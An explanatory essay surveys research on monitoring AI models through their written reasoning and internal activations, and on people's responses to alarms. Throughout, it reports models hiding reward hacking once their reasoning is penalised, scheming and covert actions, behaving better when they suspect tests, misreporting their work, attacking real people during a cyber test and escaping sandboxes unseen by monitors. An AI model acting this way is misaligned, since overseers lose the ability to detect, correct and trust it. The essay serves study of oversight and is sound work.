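*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) focuses on monitorability because nobody can measure faithfulness directly. Researchers would first have to know what reasoning the model's internal calculations carry out. They don't know this, which is partly why the written reasoning is useful.

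### How training removes the signal

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI warned developers against penalizing a model in training for suspicious reasoning that a monitor finds. When they penalized a model for thoughts about reward hacking, it learned to hide its intent and kept hacking. The monitor then flagged less, so a developer could easily conclude that the penalty had worked.

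Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the company exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

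| What Google measured | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone tracking the problem by counting hacking-related terms would have thought it had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. If hacks rose by the same 26 percent as suspicious features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

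Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The evidence comes from small runs, and the penalized model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks when training ended. But Google wasn't trying to suppress these mentions, and the model learned to hack silently three times as often. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

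Developers can weaken the signal even if they never grade the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways this could happen:

- Developers train a model's final answers to look good. The same weights produce the reasoning, so the reasoning may start to look good too.
- A penalty for long reasoning can teach the model to skip steps that a monitor would need.
- Developers read the reasoning to find loopholes in their training tasks and then close them. Suppose there are five loopholes and models write openly about four. After the developers close those four, the only one left is the one that models exploit silently.

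The last practice is still worthwhile, because it removes four of the five loopholes. But the developers shouldn't conclude from the clean reasoning afterwards that no loopholes remain.

Showing the reasoning to users could backfire in a similar way. Users might report problems that the developer missed, but the developer would also come under pressure to make the reasoning look harmless. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing it.

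They also don't rule out all training on the reasoning. Some of it might make models reason more safely, and a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in behavior. But the developer would then have a weaker monitor for checking whether the behavior had really improved.

### Bad rewards can hide misconduct too

A model can also learn to misbehave silently when its reasoning is under no pressure. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026), the only problem was a reward that favored the wrong behavior.

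Yan and Hewitt trained two versions of each of three open models, one with a reward that matched the instructions and one with a faulty reward. Both versions saw the same prompts, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by spotting a suspicious hint in the prompt.

| Task | Correct reward | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Staying within the limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Score two answers that people rated equally, one from Gemini and one from Claude | Giving equal scores | Preferring Gemini |
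| Write a program | Passing all ten tests | Passing some tests but not all |

The models trained on the faulty rewards hacked 87 percent of the time on average, compared with 5 percent for the others. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18 percent of the hacks. On the word-limit task, some answers were three times too long although the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. On the programming task, the reasoning sometimes shrank to phrases like "Output code," which gave the monitor no useful information.

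A more capable monitor helped only a little, and on the Gemini task it caught no more hacks than a weaker one. The reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer, so it contained little for a better monitor to detect.

Contradictory instructions weren't the whole explanation either. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt and kept rewarding long answers, monitorability fell for two of the models and rose for the third. The third model tended to list many topics before it answered, which gave the monitor a clue that the answer would be long.

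These results don't refute the argument about hard tasks. A model doesn't need to plan in order to write too much or to favor Gemini, so training could build those tendencies into the weights without the model ever reasoning about them in text. Real rewards are also rarely as perverse as one given for failing a test. Still, some serious misconduct might be just as easy. For example, a model that had learned to favor its maker's products could do so without mentioning it in its reasoning.

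Yan and Hewitt found a partial remedy, which they call *reward description training*:

1. Train the model as usual and save its attempts along with their rewards.
2. Show another language model the attempts on the five prompts whose rewards varied most, and ask for eight descriptions of what the reward seems to favor.
3. Keep the description that most raises the reward of a model that hasn't had the training.
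4. Start the training again with this description in half of the prompts, but teach the model to produce the resulting reasoning from the ordinary prompt alone.

The monitor then caught 85 percent of hacks instead of 18 percent. One model wrote "We need to produce buggy solution" before producing one. The method did not prevent hacking, which the models still did 79 percent of the time.

It also caused false alarms on the Gemini task, where the monitor flagged more of the correctly trained models' reasoning because an instruction to score answers as equal "regardless of response quality" looks suspicious too. A developer who learns that a reward favors Gemini regardless of quality could simply correct the reward. The descriptions might be most useful for finding such faults, and the more open reasoning might serve as a backup when a fault is hard to fix.

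### How can people measure monitorability?

The most direct way to measure monitorability is to have models misbehave in tests and count how often a monitor notices. Developers need to count false alarms as well, since a monitor that flags everything catches every hack. One of the scores that Yan and Hewitt used does this by multiplying two shares:

score = share of the badly trained model's outputs flagged × share of the well-trained model's outputs not flagged

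A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags nothing also scores 0. The average score rose from 0.17 before reward description training to 0.59 after it.

Such tests take a lot of computing, so Emmons and colleagues proposed a check of the reasoning that needs less. A language model grades each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on two scales. *Legibility* is whether the user could follow the text. *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer.

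They graded only correct answers to hard questions. On easy questions, a model may not need the reasoning it writes, and a wrong answer may come with muddled reasoning simply because the model was confused. To check the grader, they damaged good chains of thought by encoding them, filling them with nonsense or deleting important steps, and the scores fell as expected.

Five models from 2025 scored between 97 and almost 100 percent of the maximum for legibility, and between 95 and 99 percent for coverage. They lost points for circular reasoning, missing calculations and, in one model, occasional switches into Chinese.

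A high coverage score shows that the text is enough to reach the answer, but the model may have reached it another way. The scores also can't reveal a second purpose. An agent might write a complete and readable explanation of how it repaired a program but leave out why it also copied a password. Emmons and colleagues therefore recommend using their scores as an early warning of decline, alongside tests with models that deliberately try to evade a monitor.

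### What should developers disclose?

In a November 2026 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman want developers to report regularly on five conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on. They chose one indicator for each condition from 21 candidates.

| Condition | How it can fail | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks | It reasons internally instead | Raw reasoning and details of the model's design, for qualified outsiders |
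| People can read the reasoning | It drifts into shorthand | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The reasoning is faithful | The model justifies an answer it has already reached, or hides information in its wording | Results of several faithfulness tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behavior | The monitor is too weak, or cooperates with the model it watches | The share of harmful behavior that it misses |
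| Reading the reasoning works better than watching actions alone | The reasoning adds too little | The difference in performance with and without the reasoning |

A model's reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways, so one test isn't enough. Researchers can add a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and if the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it. They can alter or delete part of the reasoning to see whether the model was using it. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording carried information that a reader couldn't see.

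The last indicator in the table can be misread. Suppose a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful acts from actions alone and 85 when it also reads the reasoning. If the difference later falls from 25 to 5, the reasoning may have become less informative, or the monitor may have become better at judging actions. Only the first would be a bad sign, so the developer has to publish both detection rates to let readers tell which happened.

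Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of this information but not all of it. Each indicator had been reported by at least one of the three, which suggests that reporting the full set is feasible. But the companies mostly ran their own private tests and used different methods, so outsiders can't easily compare or repeat the tests.

Recent disclosures suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor through their reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra and said the model could do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning was still legible and informative.

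Some models can also change their reasoning on request. *Controllability* is a model's ability to reshape or obscure its reasoning, for example when it knows that someone is monitoring it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was substantially better at this than two earlier models. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 4 Argon no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro after allowing for the length of the reasoning. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any current model, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Nobody noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the test didn't exist yet. A model would probably need this ability to hide something deliberately, but a model that has it won't necessarily use it that way.

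Davies and Bearman hope that public reporting will make companies reluctant to let monitorability decline. Reporting would also assure each company that its competitors were making the same sacrifices. The GPT-6 Astra case gives this idea mixed support. OpenAI reported the decline and drew a lot of criticism for it, but released the model anyway.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A monitor can also look inside the model. As a model processes text, its units produce numbers called *activations*, which change with every token. All of a model's reasoning involves activations, even reasoning it doesn't write down.

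The simplest way to use them is a *probe*, a small classifier that looks for one thing, such as deception. Researchers collect examples in which the model is deceptive and examples in which it is honest, and record the activations at some layer. They then find the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate the two groups using the formula

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

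where *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. With only two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and *b* = −1, activations of 3 and 1 would score 4, while activations of 1 and 2 would score −1. A threshold of 0 would flag only the first pair.

A probe needs little extra compute, so it can run on every answer, because the model computes the activations anyway. But it detects only what it was trained to detect, and it may learn the wrong pattern. If most of the deceptive training examples involve a salesperson, the probe may learn to detect sales talk instead of deception. Its score also doesn't show why an answer was flagged, so a person still has to work out what the model was doing.

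Other tools show what a model is representing without a separate classifier for each concept. The *Jacobian lens*, from Anthropic's interpretability team, estimates how small changes in a middle layer affect the model's later calculations. It averages these effects over many texts to get a single rule for translating the layer's activations into concepts. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the lens might show "Texas" before the model writes "Austin."

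Some pieces of text add so much noise that they spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting activations into groups, making a separate estimate for each group, and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor results. The new version more reliably revealed the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning. They present this as early work.

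A *natural language autoencoder* describes activations in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built one from two copies of the model they wanted to study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, so the description has to contain useful information about the activations.

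Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so (evaluation awareness), and the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI investigators with access to the descriptions were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

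The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even understandable. They became more informative as training went on, but they can still contain mistakes. If four of a description's five statements are enough to reconstruct the activations, the fifth can be false with little effect on the reconstruction. Writing a description also takes much more computation than running a probe, because a full-sized language model has to write it. A developer might therefore run probes on everything and generate descriptions only for answers that look suspicious.

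These tools have become more urgent as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations directly.

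Anthropic already bases monitors for its deployed models on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defense. They are more useful alongside a monitor that reads the chain of thought, because a plan the model never writes down may still show in its activations.

Investigators couldn't use any of these tools after the Hugging Face attack. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report, which relied mostly on what the agents had written. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Developers who want to examine a model's internal activity after an incident need to keep a working copy of the model as well as records of what it did.

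Training can remove signs of misconduct from a model's internal activity, just as it can from its written reasoning. If developers penalize a model whenever a probe flags misconduct, the model may learn to represent the same plan in a form the probe doesn't detect.

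## Does training away visible misbehavior leave hidden misbehavior?

Penalizing a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to misbehave silently. Hidden failures can also come to outnumber visible ones simply because developers correct only the failures they find (the *selection argument*). Each round of corrections removes some visible failures but may leave the hidden ones, which then make up a larger share of what remains.

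Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which its developers can see 80, and they remove 90 percent of those.

| | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After correction | 8 | 20 | 28 |

A good reply to the argument, using the same numbers, is that the model has far fewer faults than before and the number of hidden ones hasn't risen. But the developers' information has become worse. For every four visible faults, there are now ten hidden ones, where there used to be one. A developer who still relied on the old ratio would see 8 faults and expect 2 hidden ones when there are actually 20.

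The argument also depends on corrections removing a smaller share of hidden faults than of visible ones. If a correction removed 90 percent of both, the ratio between them wouldn't change, and visible faults would be as good a guide to hidden ones as before.

A worse possibility is that a correction turns visible faults into hidden ones. If 15 of the 72 faults that seem to be gone are only hidden, the model has 8 visible faults and 35 hidden ones. That is fewer faults than before, but hidden faults usually do more harm because nobody acts on them. If each does five times as much harm as a visible one, the total harm rises slightly, from 180 units to 183. If the correction had removed all 72, the total harm would have fallen to 108.

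### How a narrow fault can become obvious

Training can also make a hidden fault easier to notice. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when users asked for ordinary Python programs. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from narrow bad behavior to broader and more serious misconduct emergent misalignment.

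Most users would notice praise for Nazis but not a security hole in a program. The broader misconduct worked a little like the odorant in natural gas, because people could see that something had gone wrong in training even if they never inspected the code.

The training had this effect only when the insecure code looked malicious. Models trained on secure code behaved normally, as did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggested that a model wouldn't have to be malicious to provide insecure code in response to such requests.

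The misconduct also varied with context, even before anyone tried to correct it. One model, GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time to ordinary questions and 65 percent of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task. A correction that worked only on ordinary questions would have missed the prompts where misaligned answers were more common.

### Anthropic's study of reward hacking

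In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported that emergent misalignment can arise without deliberately bad examples. In a realistic version of the training Anthropic uses for its own models, models that learned to hack their rewards also became misaligned in other ways. The researchers' explanation is that a model has already learned from its early training text to associate cheating with other misconduct, so rewarding cheating encourages the other misconduct too.

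Anthropic then gave the models ordinary safety training, which rewards answers people prefer, on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero in chat tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests of agents. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 30 percent of both kinds of test would now misbehave in none of the chats but in as many as 21 percent of the agent tasks. If Anthropic had tested only chats, it would have concluded that the problem was gone.

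A remedy called *inoculation prompting* worked better. During training, developers tell the model that reward hacking is allowed, so that hacking no longer implies bad intentions. They leave the instruction out afterwards. The method reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, although it isn't meant to stop the hacking itself. Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

In the successful version, the model saw the instruction both when it attempted the tasks and when it learned from the attempts. When the researchers instead added the instruction to finished attempts and trained a model on those, misalignment persisted, especially in agent tasks.

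### Misconduct that needs a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common corrections remove emergent misalignment or only confine it to certain contexts. In one experiment, they trained models on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python text.

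| Model | Insecure code in training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

With GPT-4o, a small amount of good data made the ordinary test almost useless. The test gave nearly the same result whether a fifth or nine-tenths of the training data was bad. The cue was also something programmers might include in a prompt every day.

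Other cues are harder to guess. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a person who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. Only someone who knew about the fish recipes would think to ask about fishing.

Inoculation prompting also left cues behind. Training had led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question came in a particular format. An inoculation prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing cut this to 1 percent or less in seven of ten training runs. But when the researchers put that prompt back, the model called itself Hitler almost every time. It sometimes did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation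 prompt caused much less trouble, so this result doesn't show what usually happens.

This is the clearest evidence that a correction can worsen a fault as well as fail to remove it. When the cue was present, the behavior was about three times as common as before the correction.

Most of the other results fit the more hopeful reading of the selection argument. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, only 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned even with the coding prompt. That was still about ten times the rate without the prompt, but far below the 25 percent in the table. Dubiński and colleagues also found that inoculation left weaker cues when the training data included the model's reasoning, or when GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's. The experiments were small and didn't use rewards, which may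 be why inoculation looks worse in them than in Anthropic's study.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a larger experiment with a different kind of cue. Researchers trained Hacker-Opus, a model about the size of Claude Opus, on 80 real training tasks they knew to be hackable. In simulations, it carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its rewards and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well in tests that had no clear grader. A developer who tested it only by chatting with it might have found nothing wrong.

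### Has the model stopped scheming?

*Scheming* means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and Apollo Research, a research organization, tried to train models not to scheme. The researchers measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

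The researchers taught o3 and o4-mini to read a set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and require the model to report any that occur. If the model can't comply, it must refuse and alert someone. Other researchers separately built more than 180 test environments so that the models couldn't succeed just by remembering the training tasks.

| Test | Before training | After training |
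|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations like those of real users | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The covert actions nearly disappeared, but deception in realistic conversations fell by only about half. OpenAI measured the two differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why deception fell less.

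As OpenAI points out, a model that has stopped scheming and one that has learned to hide it look the same from outside. Telling them apart is harder still because the trained models more often mentioned that they might be in a test. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*, a summary of the research, reports that such mentions rose from 0.9 to 5.5 percent of cases for o4-mini and from 2.3 to 4.5 percent for o3. When the researchers removed these thoughts from a model's reasoning, covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and when they inserted them, covert actions fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

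Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognizing the tests. But the cases where they wrote that they were being tested can explain only part of it. For o3, such cases rose by 2.2 percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6 points. Even if o3 would have acted covertly in all of the extra cases, they would account for less than a fifth of the fall. For o4-mini, they would account for at most about 55 percent. Either the training really reduced scheming, or the models often recognized tests without writing it down.

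Developers can get better evidence of whether training reduced misbehavior or hid it by keeping one detection method out of training. If they train a model until one monitor flags 90 percent fewer violations, and a second monitor never used in training also flags about 90 percent fewer, the misbehavior has probably declined. If the second monitor flags only 20 percent fewer, the model has probably learned to avoid detection by the first. This test works only if the two monitors look for different signs and the developers don't start training against the second.

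### Why a quiet test proves less than it used to

The newest models often suspect that they are being tested (evaluation awareness). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models are losing several of the properties that let monitors catch them. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

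Suppose, for example, that one model in ten has a serious fault, and a test exposes the fault in 90 percent of the models that have it. A model that passes then has about a 1 percent chance of being faulty. Now suppose that faulty models recognize the test 96 percent of the time and behave well whenever they do. The test then exposes fewer than 4 percent of them, and a model that passes still has a 9.7 percent chance of being faulty, compared with 10 percent before the test.

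Mythos 5.2 is probably not as bad a case as this. A model can suspect that it is being tested without being sure, and it may still behave as it would have anyway. Mythos 5.2 might also be suspicious in real use, and a model that suspected a test in 96 percent of its ordinary work would have little reason to behave differently in an actual test.

So it matters how much the suspicion changes what models do, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic had investigators examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that a judge found awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that, readers can't tell how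 far to discount the results.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly in a quick experiment. On a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34 percent of the time. After peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent.

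Fable 5.2 cheated less than earlier models on peralice's benchmark, but its cheating was harder to spot, as the selection argument predicts. It cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, and at first seemed remarkably honest. When peralice skimmed the runs that the grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong, but the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. The post doesn't show that training against visible cheating caused this pattern, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

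In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found that tests can also make models look worse than they are. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. But telling it the test's purpose improved its behavior considerably, and telling it a false purpose for the test made its behavior worse.

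A model that thinks a test measures its hacking skills may ignore a restriction that it would respect if it thought the test measured obedience. This may explain peralice's result, since the added line also told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured behavior. If so, developers should worry more about whether a model guesses what a test measures than about whether it suspects a test.

Misbehavior in a test is still informative when the model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations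 where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take misbehavior seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

Misbehavior during testing is a good reason to act, but its absence is weak evidence of safety. Developers can compensate by watching what models do outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with audits that deliberately stress the model's alignment.

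### Can safety measures make the first disaster worse?

So far, the selection argument has assumed that people use a model the same way before and after a correction. But a company that sees 8 faults instead of 80 may trust the model with more work. If the workload quadruples, the remaining 28 faults could cause as many failures as 112 would have before.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, develop a similar worry into an argument against AI safety measures in general. It has four premises.

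1. AI will cause a catastrophe at some point. Their suggested minimum is 10,000 deaths.
2. A first catastrophe involving more capable AI will probably leave the world worse off than one involving less capable AI.
3. Safety measures postpone the first catastrophe, by which time AI will probably be more capable.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't adopt safety measures. The three philosophers compare such measures to chalk for a rock climber who can't avoid falling, since a better grip only lets the climber fall from higher up. They present the conclusion as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects it to say which premise is false. The argument doesn't count against safety measures everywhere, since some things, such as clean scalpels, don't become more dangerous over time.

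The first premise is the easiest to doubt, because safety measures might prevent a catastrophe altogether. Suppose a catastrophe is certain without the measures and would do 10 units of harm, while a catastrophe with them would come later and do 30. The measures still reduce expected harm if they lower the chance of a catastrophe to less than one in three.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, which they consider unlikely. They argue that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, and that preventing all serious harm takes great precision that causing it doesn't require. Even if AI helped with safety, the danger would sometimes outpace the safeguards by chance.

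Some of UK AISI's results support their pessimism. The institute had models try to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, closed environments that restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, ifeng reports, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. But the tested version had its safeguards switched off and still refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Monitors are becoming less effective against newer models, but these results don't come close to showing that a catastrophe is certain.

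A second reply is that we should count deaths from every catastrophe, not just the first. Suppose three successive catastrophes would kill 10,000, 100,000 and a million people, and a safety measure can prevent only the smallest. With the measure, the first catastrophe to occur kills ten times as many people, but 10,000 fewer die in total. Cappelen and colleagues accept this reasoning when the later disasters are certain to happen anyway. But they argue that in reality an early disaster might make people more careful, while a good safety record might attract investment and bring a final disaster closer.

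They may be right about investment, but people don't reliably learn from early disasters. The New London explosion led to a law within months. But in Dallas, the gas company didn't question its pipes after explosions destroyed two houses in two days, and a third explosion killed a girl. Allowing a smaller disaster in the hope that people will learn from it is certain to do harm, and they may not learn.

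People can also challenge the second premise by limiting the damage a failure can do, for example by restricting what an agent can reach. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, but they doubt that any would be enough in the worst case, partly because some harm can't be undone. They also concede that a measure that both prevents and softens failures could be worth having, even if the first failure comes later, when systems are more capable.

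Safety measures differ more than the third premise implies. A correction that removes only the visible faults makes a system look ready for more responsibility, so it may well postpone a failure until the system is more powerful. A warning gives people a reason to stop before then. The argument therefore applies best to corrections that improve a model's appearance more than its behavior, and least to conspicuous failures, as long as people stop when they notice one.

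## Will people notice the signal and act on it?

A warning about an AI system protects people only if a person or another program acts on it. People's willingness to act depends on how many earlier warnings were false. When failures are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, and 100 of them are harmful. An alarm that catches 95 percent of the harmful actions, but also goes off for 1 percent of the harmless ones, will produce 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.94 percent of the alarms are real. Catching every harmful action would raise that share only to 0.99 percent. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more.

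| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

Designers usually have to accept more misses to get fewer false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for an automatic check that decides whether the company's coding agent may carry out an action. A quick first stage blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. When a slower stage reviewed everything the quick one had blocked, false alarms fell to 0.4 percent, but misses rose to 17 percent.

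If 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, the slower stage would remove about 81,000 false alarms per million actions and let through about 10 more harmful actions. About 1 alarm in 49 would be real, compared with 1 in 900 without that stage. The miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

### Why people stop responding

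Ignoring an alarm can be sensible. If checking an alarm takes 10 minutes and catching a real one saves five hours of repairs, an alarm with a 1 percent chance of being real is worth only 3 minutes of checking. Busy people learn to skip such alarms and then skip the real ones too, which is called *alarm fatigue*.

Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded the alarms from patient monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that warned of abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89 percent were false.

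People don't ignore every web browser warning, and a warning's design seems to affect whether they heed it. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt's study of more than 25 million security warnings, found that Chrome users clicked through about 70 percent of warnings that a connection might not be secure, while Firefox users clicked through about a third. Users of both browsers were much more likely to heed warnings about malicious software and fake websites.

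People with odor fatigue stop noticing a smell, even if it has never been a false alarm. An instrument, or someone who has just come in from outside, can still detect it. People with alarm fatigue still notice the alarm but have learned to disregard it, as the couple in Jackson did after a technician told them the gas they smelled was safe. The remedy for alarm fatigue is to make the alarms more trustworthy. A louder alarm won't help much, and neither will a colleague who has heard the same false alarms.

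On-screen warnings can have both problems. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings and found that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. Changing the warning's appearance reduced the drop. But a new design won't hold people's attention for long if the warning is still usually wrong.

### Do people read permission requests?

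Coding agents often ask the user to approve a command before they run it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them, so they are willing to say no when an agent asks about something less routine.

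Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the software made one permission request display a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did no damage.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Adding human approval to the check would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943.

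Fatigue explains part of this result. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Even early on, they approved most of the dangerous commands, perhaps because some didn't read the request and others read it without seeing the danger.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. It found a smaller difference in real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Claude did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

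Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. People may switch off a safeguard that interrupts them too often.

### Standing notices

Many chatbots permanently display a notice that AI can make mistakes. This notice is never strictly a false alarm, but it looks the same beside right and wrong answers, so users can't use it to decide which answers to check.

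Older research on fake websites suggests that people mostly ignore passive warnings, which don't block the page. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, sent 60 people fake emails that led to fraudulent sites. When the browser interrupted people and made them choose what to do, 79 percent heeded the warning. Only one person heeded a passive warning.

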